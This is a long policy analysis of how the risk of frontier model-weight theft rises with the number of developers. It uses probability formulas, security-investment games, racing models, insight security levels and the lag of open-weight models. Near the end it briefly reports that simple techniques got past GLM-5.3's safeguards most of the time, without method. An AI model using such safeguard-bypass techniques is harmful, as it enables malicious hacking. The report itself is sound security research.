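The largest training runs are harder to judge. As of September 2026, the largest that Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. At that rate, a run in September 2026 should have been more than ten times the size of Grok 3. Kumar and Manning's range for the number of models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026 includes zero, but it seems more likely that developers have stopped revealing how much compute they use than that none of them has trained a much larger model. If so, a regulator that relies on public estimates would miss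 the models it most needs to know about.

### What brings developers in and what keeps them out

Training a model with 10^25 FLOP is no longer very expensive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Many large companies and most governments could afford that, and compute keeps getting cheaper, so cost alone will not stop the number of developers above this threshold from rising.

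Catching up with the leaders costs far more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, represents about $35 billion of investment. In the central scenario of Epoch AI's forecast, the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI's staff first assumed even higher spending, but lowered the figure because the implied electricity demand looked unreasonable. In the low scenario, investors lose interest and only one or two developers keep spending at the top level. In the high scenario, investors expect AI to earn trillions, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion, and many more companies train near the frontier. More capital therefore raises the price of entry but also pays for more entrants, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

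xAI shows that enough money can buy a place quickly. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and by February 2025 it had trained the first model in Epoch's database above 10^26 FLOP. Few founders can raise money on that scale, though.

A newcomer also needs chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that at the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI used perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Meta's labs used about another 15 per cent. More than half was therefore used for other purposes, and a newcomer could in principle rent some of it. But Epoch AI also reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of global AI computing power at that time, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of these companies train frontier models themselves or have invested in companies that do, so they have less reason than an independent supplier to help a new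 competitor.

States can get around some of these limits, because they don't need a model to make a profit. Aramco's place on the list shows that a state-owned company can pass 10^25 FLOP. China has the engineers and the money to support more frontier developers, but fewer advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. A training run that took three months at Colossus 2 would take more than three years at Horinger. Chinese developers can spread a run over several sites or train more efficiently, so having fewer chips probably delays them more than it excludes them.

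Some developers also drop out. Inflection was one of the first three companies above 10^25 FLOP, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling software to businesses. A merger doesn't always reduce the number of frontier developers. When xAI became part of SpaceX, the number stayed the same and xAI gained a richer parent company. A company that stops training new models still has the weights of its old ones, so the number of organisations with weights to steal falls more slowly than the number still competing.

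## How does the risk of theft change with each added developer?

Each organisation that holds a frontier model gives thieves one more place to steal from. Suppose every developer has the same chance, p, of losing a model in a given year, and a theft at one makes no difference to the chance at another. A single developer avoids theft with a chance of 1 − p, and n developers all avoid it with a chance of (1 − p)^n. So:

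Chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table works this out for a p of 5 per cent, which is only an illustration.

| Developers | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Average years to the first theft | Value of p that would keep the yearly chance at 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.1 | 0.5% |

Going from five developers to twenty raises the yearly chance of at least one theft from 23 to 64 per cent. To bring it back to 23 per cent, every developer would have to cut its own chance of theft to roughly a quarter, including the original five, whose systems had not changed. Each added developer raises the overall chance by less than the one before. The sixth adds 3.9 percentage points and the twenty-first only 1.8, because by then a theft somewhere is already likely.

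Nobody knows the value of p. RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence of safety, because developers with models above 10^25 FLOP had a combined total of only about twenty years of exposure by then. The chance of no theft over those twenty years would be 36 per cent if p were 5 per cent, and still about one in twenty if p were 14 per cent. A state that copied a model would also have good reason to keep it secret.

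### Weak developers and weak models

Using the same p for every developer is unrealistic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Suppose, again for illustration, that five developers with strong security each have a 2 per cent chance of having a model stolen in a year, and fifteen with weak security each have a 10 per cent chance.

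| Protection | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Five developers at 2%, fifteen at 10% | 81% |
| The five strong developers become perfect | 79% |
| The fifteen weak developers improve to 5% | 58% |
| The fifteen weak developers improve to 2% | 33% |

If all the models are equally dangerous, further security spending by the well-protected developers barely reduces the risk to the public. Halving the risk of theft at the poorly protected ones reduces it far more and might well be cheaper, since basic measures cost less than defences against a state.

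The conclusion changes if the weak developers' models are much less capable than the strong developers' models. A developer's expected harm is its chance of theft multiplied by the harm its model could do. If the theft of a strong developer's model has a harm score of 100, the strong developers contribute 10 points of expected harm a year. The weak developers' contribution depends on how capable their models are.

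| Harm score of a weak developer's model | Expected harm from the fifteen weak developers | Share of all expected harm that comes from the five strong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 6% |
| 20 | 30 | 25% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 57% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 87% |

On average the weak developers lose fifteen times as many models as the strong ones, so the leaders account for most of the harm only if a follower's model is less than a fifteenth as harmful as theirs. That is a large gap, but harm probably doesn't fall smoothly as models get weaker. A model that can almost help a novice build a biological weapon may do little damage, while a slightly better one may do a great deal. Fifteen developers with models just past that point would be a serious problem even if the leaders were well ahead, but they would matter much less if their models fell short of it. Stealing a model no better than those anyone can download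 would add almost no danger.

### Shared suppliers and selective attackers

Developers also buy from the same suppliers, so a security failure at one supplier can affect several developers. In March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software library, and used it to breach Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help produce training data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach had put the companies' training methods at risk, that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened investigations. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships*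 (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, put the number of affected firms in the thousands.

Mercor supplied data, so it had no obvious reason to hold its customers' weights. Sharing a cloud provider is more dangerous because the weights are on its machines.

To see what a shared supplier does to the arithmetic, let q be the yearly chance that the supplier fails and exposes every developer, and let r be each developer's own separate risk:

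Chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)^n

If q is 2 per cent and r is about 3.1 per cent, each developer's total risk is still 5 per cent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 16 per cent with five developers and 47 per cent with twenty. Both figures are lower than before because some thefts now happen together. But the chance that all five developers lose their models in the same year rises from about one in three million to at least one in fifty. No developer can reduce its risk below 2 per cent by improving only its own systems. A newcomer that uses the same supplier adds less to the chance of at least one theft than an independent one would, but it also gives attackers another reason to attack the supplier.

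Developers also share attackers. US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based AI firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation doesn't take the weights, but the campaigns show the same groups targeting four developers. An attacker that learns something useful from attacking one developer will probably try it on others.

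The basic formula also assumes that every new developer attracts new attacks. That is reasonable for criminals who try every company they can find, but less so for the best state hacking teams, which according to RAND give top priority to only a handful of operations. If such a team can make five attempts a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the yearly risk of at least one theft is 23 per cent whether it has five targets or twenty.

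But a good team will look for the easiest targets. If it can attack only strong developers, and each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, five attempts give it a 10 per cent chance of stealing at least one model. If it can instead attack five weak developers, with a 10 per cent chance of success each time, its chance of stealing at least one rises to 41 per cent. Another ten weak developers would not increase that chance, because the team can still make only five attempts.

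The least secure developer also tends to be easier to steal from as the number of developers grows, even if newcomers are no less secure on average. If each developer's security is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, the lowest of n scores averages 100 ÷ (n + 1), which is about 17 for five developers and 5 for twenty.

### How developers respond to one another

So far we have treated each developer's protection as a fixed number. In practice, how much a company spends on security depends partly on what other companies do. Economists study this kind of problem as a game and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

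In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian compared three ways separate efforts can combine, using a city's defences as an example. In the total-effort case, the strength of the wall depends on everyone's combined work. In the weakest-link case, the city's safety depends on the lowest point of the wall. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest one matters. Each player bears the burden of its own effort and benefits if the defences hold.

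In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest do nothing. In the weakest-link case, the player with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort, and the others match it because any extra effort would be wasted.

Varian then added players who benefit equally but have different costs. A larger group is more likely to include someone with very low costs, which makes total-effort systems more reliable, and someone with very high costs, which makes weakest-link systems less reliable. In the weakest-link case, if P(x) is the chance that the defences hold when the lowest effort is x, the players stop where the benefit of a little more effort, P′(x), equals the *highest* cost in the group. The group as a whole would do best with more effort, up to the point where P′(x) equals the *average* cost. With identical players the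 two costs are the same and adding players does no harm, so the number of developers matters in Varian's weakest-link case only because their costs differ.

The weakest-link model fits AI developers fairly well when several of them hold the same dangerous capability, because a thief needs only one copy. It fits less well when it assumes that a player gains nothing from being better than the weakest. A developer whose rival loses a model still has its own property to protect, so it won't drop to the rival's level. The weakest-link result probably applies best to the expensive protections against states, which developers no longer have a commercial incentive to add. The total-effort model better describes joint work, such as persuading chip makers to improve their products, and the best-shot model describes a defence that one company invents and the others copy.

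Varian also considered an attacker who chooses how hard to try. If defending costs less relative to the defender's stake than attacking costs relative to the attacker's stake, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep it away. If the reverse is true, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps trying. A small developer facing a state is more likely than a large developer to be in the second position.

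### When only the weakest gets robbed

In Varian's weakest-link case, one failure hurts every player, but a thief looking for a model may rob only the least protected developer. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) calls this the weakest-target game and analyses it alongside Varian's three cases. Players in the paper's games can also buy self-insurance, which reduces the loss from an attack without changing its likelihood, as a backup does for a deleted file.

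| Game | What happens with more players | Closest case among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Protection pays only if a player's expected loss exceeds the cost multiplied by the number of players, so it becomes rarer | Joint work on defences |
| Weakest link | A single doubtful player can make everyone else give up, and a larger group is more likely to have one | Keeping a capability that several developers hold out of circulation |
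| Best shot | Players wait for someone else to act, and it gets harder to agree on paying one of them to do it | A defence that others can copy |
| Weakest target, where the attack always works | Players insure less and gamble more on being slightly safer than someone else | A state that can break into any developer |
| Weakest target, where protection can stop the attack | Full protection lasts only while every player finds it no dearer than insurance | Criminals and industrial spies |

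Grossklags and colleagues got the opposite total-effort result from Varian because they averaged the players' efforts, while Varian added them up. In an average, each player's effort counts for less as the group grows.

The theft formula also applies to the weakest link. If each player has a small chance of giving up on protection, the chance that at least one does is 1 minus the chance that none do. At 5 per cent each, that is 23 per cent for five players and 64 per cent for twenty. Merely expecting someone to give up is enough to make the others stop paying for protection, because one failure would make it worthless.

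The weakest-target game has no settled outcome if attacks always succeed. The least protected player would rather be just above the next one, which then wants to move above it in turn. Players end up choosing at random, and a player insures itself fully with this probability:

1 − (c ÷ L)^(1 ÷ (n − 1))

If full insurance costs half the expected loss from an attack, each player insures 16 per cent of the time in a group of five and under 4 per cent in a group of twenty. Players insure less often in a large group because there is a good chance that someone else will be the victim.

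Grossklags, Christin and Chuang showed in *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents* that when players have unequal costs, a single player with expensive protection is enough to break the full-protection outcome. That player insures itself instead, and its rivals see that they can cut their own spending and still be harder to rob than it is. AI developers don't have insurance in quite this sense, because a backup doesn't help when a thief copies a model. The nearest equivalent is a successor model that is almost ready, which limits the developer's loss from a theft but not the public's.

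The main difference between this game and AI security is who suffers from a theft. In the weakest-target game, players who escape the attack lose nothing, so an all-powerful planner might leave one player unprotected to draw the attacker away from the others. That would be a terrible idea with a dangerous AI model, because its theft could harm everyone. A decoy would draw the attacker away safely, and Anthropic's plan to plant fake weights is a limited version of one.

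Thieves choose among AI developers as in the weakest-target game, but the harm spreads as in the weakest-link game. This combination is worse than either game alone because a developer that stays slightly ahead of its least secure rival may have done enough to protect itself without making the public any safer. Grossklags and colleagues acknowledged that real situations may mix several of their games. They also assumed that costs rise in proportion to effort and that players know one another's position, but neither assumption holds for AI developers.

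### Does expertise help?

Frontier developers have good security teams that understand how one company's failure affects the rest. In *Are Security Experts Useful?*, Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues tested whether this kind of understanding makes a group safer. Their naive players buy protection whenever their own expected loss is at least its cost. Their experts also consider what everyone else will do. Replacing naive players with selfish experts never raised the expected level of protection in the total-effort, weakest-link or best-shot game, and it often lowered it. In the best-shot game, the experts rely on others to provide protection, and in the weakest-link game, they hold back because they expect someone else to fail.

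Johnson and colleagues varied the number of experts in a group of fixed size, but their formulas also show the effect of enlarging the group. The table shows the chance that everyone is protected in the weakest-link game when protection costs 5 per cent of the largest possible loss and each player's loss is random.

| Players | Group of five | Group of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 77% | 36% |
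| Selfish experts who know everyone's losses | 77% | 36% |
| Selfish experts who know only their own losses | 71% | 0% |
| Experts who cooperate | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In the third row, an expert pays for protection only if it is confident enough that everyone else will pay too, and with nineteen other players it never is. Real developers are probably most like these experts, since each knows its own losses better than its rivals'. The zero exaggerates the problem, though, because in the game one failure makes everybody's protection worthless, while a real developer still benefits from protecting its own weights when another developer fails.

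The last row is the more useful result. Cooperating experts share the total cost in proportion to what each stands to lose, so a player with little at stake no longer has to pay the full price of its own protection. In this game, sharing the cost removes almost all of the added damage that comes with a larger group.

### More teams in a race

Competition can also make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

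If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is:

1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

The chance is zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ at 2 and e at 1, it is 60 per cent for five teams and 90 per cent for twenty. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it probably won't win in a large field, so it has less to lose by being careless.

More teams also raise the risk of disaster when every team knows all the others' capabilities. They can lower it only when each team knows just its own capability. In that case only the less capable teams take risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them will win. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. But the same formula gives 55 per cent with twenty teams, because that much competition makes even capable teams careless.

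Armstrong and colleagues were writing about accidents, but their argument partly applies to theft, since a company can gain time by neglecting security as well as safety. The risk of theft may depend even more on the number of developers, because a thief can steal from a team that is losing the race, whereas only the winner's precautions matter in their model.

A newer analysis, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is more realistic in that companies can respond to their rivals' progress and all share a risk of disaster. But it assumes that a model creates risk only after a delay, once its capabilities become public, whereas an intruder can steal a model before the company announces it.

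### Repeat thefts and total staff

After one model has been stolen, how much risk other targets add depends on whether the thief shares it. If the thief posts the weights online, other developers with models of similar ability would have little left to keep secret, and stealing a second model would hardly matter. But a state that steals a model for its own use will probably keep it to itself, so a second theft could give the same capability to another state or to a criminal group.

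Even if only the first theft matters, adding developers makes it likely to happen sooner. With a p of 5 per cent, the average wait is 4.4 years for five developers and about a year and a half for twenty. For instance, a longer wait could give defenders time to develop vaccines or repair software before a thief can use the model. Each more capable generation of models also gives thieves something new to steal.

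A different objection is that some of the exposure depends on the total number of people and buildings, regardless of how many firms they belong to. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note on whether to merge the West's leading AI projects, makes this point about attack surface (all the places where an attacker could get in). More projects means more security systems, but a large enough single project could have more staff and offices to attack than several small ones.

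The theft formula can include both. Let w be the yearly chance that a firm's central systems fail, u the chance that any one person with access leaks a model, and S the total number of such people:

Chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − w)^n × (1 − u)^S

Suppose w is 2 per cent per firm, u is 0.02 per cent per person, and five firms each have 200 people with access. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 26 per cent. If the same 1,000 people are spread over twenty firms, the chance rises to 45 per cent. If each of the twenty firms has 200 people with access, it rises to 70 per cent. The objection is therefore strongest when a new firm hires its staff from existing firms that don't replace the people who leave.

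Smaller firms might also be less tempting targets. Forethought suggests that a single large project could provoke earlier and more serious attacks, which would make w higher for a large firm than for a small one. But a thief after a particular capability has little reason to care about a firm's size, and a small firm with a frontier model may be the easiest place to steal it.

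## What can security still protect as training methods and tools spread?

Guarding a model's weights keeps its capabilities scarce only until other developers match them independently. Once one of those developers publishes an equally good model, a thief has little reason to steal the original. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the ability to train strong models spreads, and much of that spread involves no theft of weights.

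### Published methods and departing staff

Much of what a developer needs to know is already public. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The same year, other researchers published the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way to train a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. RAND points out that anyone who had obtained this technique before publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. Free software such as PyTorch and Nvidia's Megatron-LM handles much of the engineering, including the difficult job of splitting a model across thousands of chips.

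Catching up with a leading AI developer can cost far less than developing the same methods first. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. RAND cites analysts who put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. A company that reads DeepSeek's technical report can avoid repeating some of DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

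A security team can't recall a published method. A developer can stop publishing, but that protects only what it discovers from then on.

Engineers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, home to several leading developers, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop an employee from joining a competitor. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, much of a frontier team's experience moved in a single deal. A confidentiality agreement can protect a document or a specific trade secret, but it does much less to stop an engineer from using their memory of which approaches failed. A developer can slow this spread of knowledge by limiting how many people know a whole training recipe, but that also slows its own research.

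### Cheaper computation

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. RAND reports that this requirement halved about every eight months for language models released between 2012 and 2023, which made training nearly three times as efficient each year. If that continues, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. In the third year, the compute needed will fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Chips are also getting cheaper, so the cost of training falls faster than the FLOP count.

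The cost of using a model has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate covers the price of running a trained model, so it doesn't mean that a newcomer can train a frontier model for a thirteenth of last year's price.

The cost of running a model still matters for security because a thief has to pay to run a stolen one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the cost of running several models in a simulated attack on a company network. One long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu that got equally far. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19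 but did less well. Some capable models don't need a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

One developer's security has little effect on the spread of training methods and tools. The developer can keep its own efficiency techniques secret for a time, but it can't stop other researchers from finding them or chip makers from improving their products. Governments can restrict chip exports, but that is separate from developer security.

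### Distillation and open-weight starting points

A follower that wants to distil a model needs a large set of its answers. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples to improve smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. RAND thinks distillation from reasoning models was one of the techniques that let DeepSeek compete with leading US models on several benchmarks using about a tenth of the computing power. The campaigns that US agencies described in September 2026 suggest that several Chinese companies consider distillation worth considerable effort.

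The developer of the stronger model can close suspicious accounts, limit each customer's queries, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but they can't stop it entirely, because the company sells the model's answers. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it probably helps followers catch up more than it helps them overtake the leader.

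A follower can also download an open-weight model and train it further, which skips the most expensive stage. Only the developer deciding whether to publish the model can slow this route. RAND is particularly concerned about techniques applied after the main training run, because a small team or even one person can afford to use them on a public model. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best commercial ones.

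### Training across many sites

Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates after every step, so developers put them close together with very fast connections. Newer methods reduce this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In 2023, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo experiment used eight groups of chips and matched the results of ordinary training while sending 500 times less data between the groups.

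In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method to train INTELLECT-1 on computers spread over three continents. The model had 10 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the run used roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10^25. Large companies have done much larger training runs across their own buildings and networks. Google, for example, used several data centres to train Gemini Ultra. Distributed training therefore seems most useful to rich companies and states that have plenty of chips but no single site large enough to hold them.

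A developer can't stop others from training models across multiple sites. If it trains this way itself, it has to guard a copy of the weights at every site, which is harder to combine with the SL5 Task Force's single-building weight enclaves.

### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

Security can do the most to protect algorithmic insights that aren't yet public. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, extended RAND's work on model weights to cover these insights. It drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, in the same nine categories RAND had used for weights. Of these vectors, 38 also apply to weights, and the other six are specific to insights, mainly because people can tell each other an insight.

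RAND then defined five insight security levels (ISLs), aimed at the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. A developer could choose different levels for each, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds for insights | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test copies of AI systems, intrusion detection | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research stays within the teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
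| ISL3 | Formal compartments, labels on sensitive documents, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Research networks with no outside connection, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, strict travel rules | Likely to change how the company operates |
| ISL5 | No staff shared between the top compartments, no remote work, on-site living quarters | Security takes priority even when systems are down |

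The main method at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but it can't do that with an insight that dozens of researchers remember. The most valuable insights can also be small and simple. Experts told RAND that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

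The experts were most worried about people. They thought even amateurs could exploit some human failures, such as carelessness with passwords or a former employee who talks. They disagreed about whether the response should include soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic leaks. Most of those with a background in intelligence considered these measures essential for stopping states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money.

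An insight is harder to contain when more developers know it, even if each is careful. Suppose each person who knows an insight has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. If 200 people at one company know it, the yearly chance of a leak is 18 per cent. If twenty companies discover it independently and 200 people at each know it, the chance is 98 per cent, though an insight that widely known is hardly a secret even before it leaks.

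A stolen training insight is worth less to most thieves than a stolen model, because they also need chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. But a rival that has all three can apply the insight to every model it trains from then on, which can shorten its lag behind the leaders. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year and algorithms are becoming three times as efficient each year, so the leaders' effective compute grows about 15-fold a year and doubles roughly every three months. A rival three months behind could therefore catch up, in principle, by stealing one technique that makes training twice as efficient.

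ISL3 is a sensible target for a frontier developer's most important unpublished techniques. RAND compares it to what defence contractors already do. The higher levels would burden ordinary research so much that they make sense only for a few insights, and only until rivals find those insights independently.

### How far behind are the followers?

The most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It matches each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open-weight model appeared in the following month. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was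 177 days behind.

These lags don't show a clear trend. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a different index and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores may make followers look closer than they are. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on a different Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted in October that it scored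 above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

Followers have been further behind in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI's researchers found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on their cyber index, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier (Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's latest tests, on three new simulated networks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, about five months before Kimi's open weights came out (AISI (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*).

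Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in general ability when its weights were released, but about five months behind in hacking. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, showed a similar gap. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A regulator deciding how long a model needs protection should therefore use the lag in the dangerous capability rather than the lag in general scores.

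### What guarding the weights buys

Suppose a capability first appears in a developer's model, and an open-weight model matches it L days later. If a thief steals the first model when the capability is *a* days old, the theft brings the capability forward by:

Time gained = L − a, or zero if *a* is greater than L

For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its general score when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November.

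| Date of a theft of Claude Fable 5.1 | Days gained over waiting for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| 1 July, if the model was finished by then | 126 |
| 1 September, the day of release | 64 |
| 1 October | 34 |
| 1 November | 3 |
| 4 November or later | 0 |

By this measure, Anthropic's security for Claude Fable 5.1 could have delayed the spread of its general abilities by about two months after release. For Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, the delay could have been 148 days. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and the best open-weight model scored 337, so security could still delay the spread of the newest model's abilities.

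A thief gains the most time by stealing a model before its release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and the first row of the table shows how much that could matter. A security duty that began only on the release date would miss the period when protection is most valuable.

Freely available models take longer to catch up in hacking, about 195 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, 84 days later, Claude Fable 5.1. At that pace, a developer would have two or three models at a time that are ahead of anything freely available. It could relax the most expensive protections on older models once freely available models matched them, but each new model would need those protections for about 195 days.

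An old model can still be worth stealing after competitors release models with the same score. Two models with the same score can differ in one dangerous skill, so somebody has to test that particular capability before relaxing a security duty. Weights can also reveal some of the techniques a developer used to make them, which may still be secret. Apart from theft, a developer has to prevent sabotage for as long as customers use the model, whatever competitors have released.

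The time that security gains is also an upper limit, because a thief who fails at one developer may steal a similar model from another. More developers shorten it further. Suppose that each company working towards an open-weight version of a capability takes 12 months on average, with the same chance of finishing in any month. The average wait for the first to finish is 12 months with one company, six with two and three with four. As the number of developers rises, more models need guarding at once, but each needs it for less time.

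### Do the leaders stay ahead?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer gets more from its computing budget, which helps the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. If both effects are strong, dangerous capabilities should appear at a few leading developers and then spread to many others, while the leaders develop newer capabilities.

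Both are visible in Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores:

| Model | Released | Weights | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Closed | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 | By September 2026 | Open | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | Closed | 171 |

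GLM-5.3 made abilities from the spring available to anyone with suitable computers, consistent with the access effect. The closed frontier had meanwhile risen from 165 to 171 on the index, so the leaders were still ahead. The time lag is a more informative measure, since nobody knows how much extra harm an index point represents. The lag on general ability was around three months in October 2025, four in the first part of 2026 and three again in December, so the leaders' advantage isn't growing.

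This is an imperfect test of the theory. Pilz and colleagues focused on developers' spending on computing, whereas these figures compare closed models with open ones. Distillation can narrow the gap without the follower spending much more, and a company's best unreleased model doesn't appear in the index. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Still, the pattern fits the worked timeline well. Protection matters most at the developers that reach a capability first, and it matters only while their lead lasts.

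### Is a few months enough?

Some commentators think the lead is already too short to be worth defending. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks that use AI. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that governments no longer thought they could keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. Uren agreed, arguing that freely available models had closed the gap.

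That judgment was premature in June, given how badly Kimi K3 performed in the official tests a month later. By September it was much more accurate. Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and judged that the model significantly increased malicious users' hacking ability. If a comparable model will be free to download within six months, a developer can reasonably ask why it should slow its research for years to reach SL4 or SL5.

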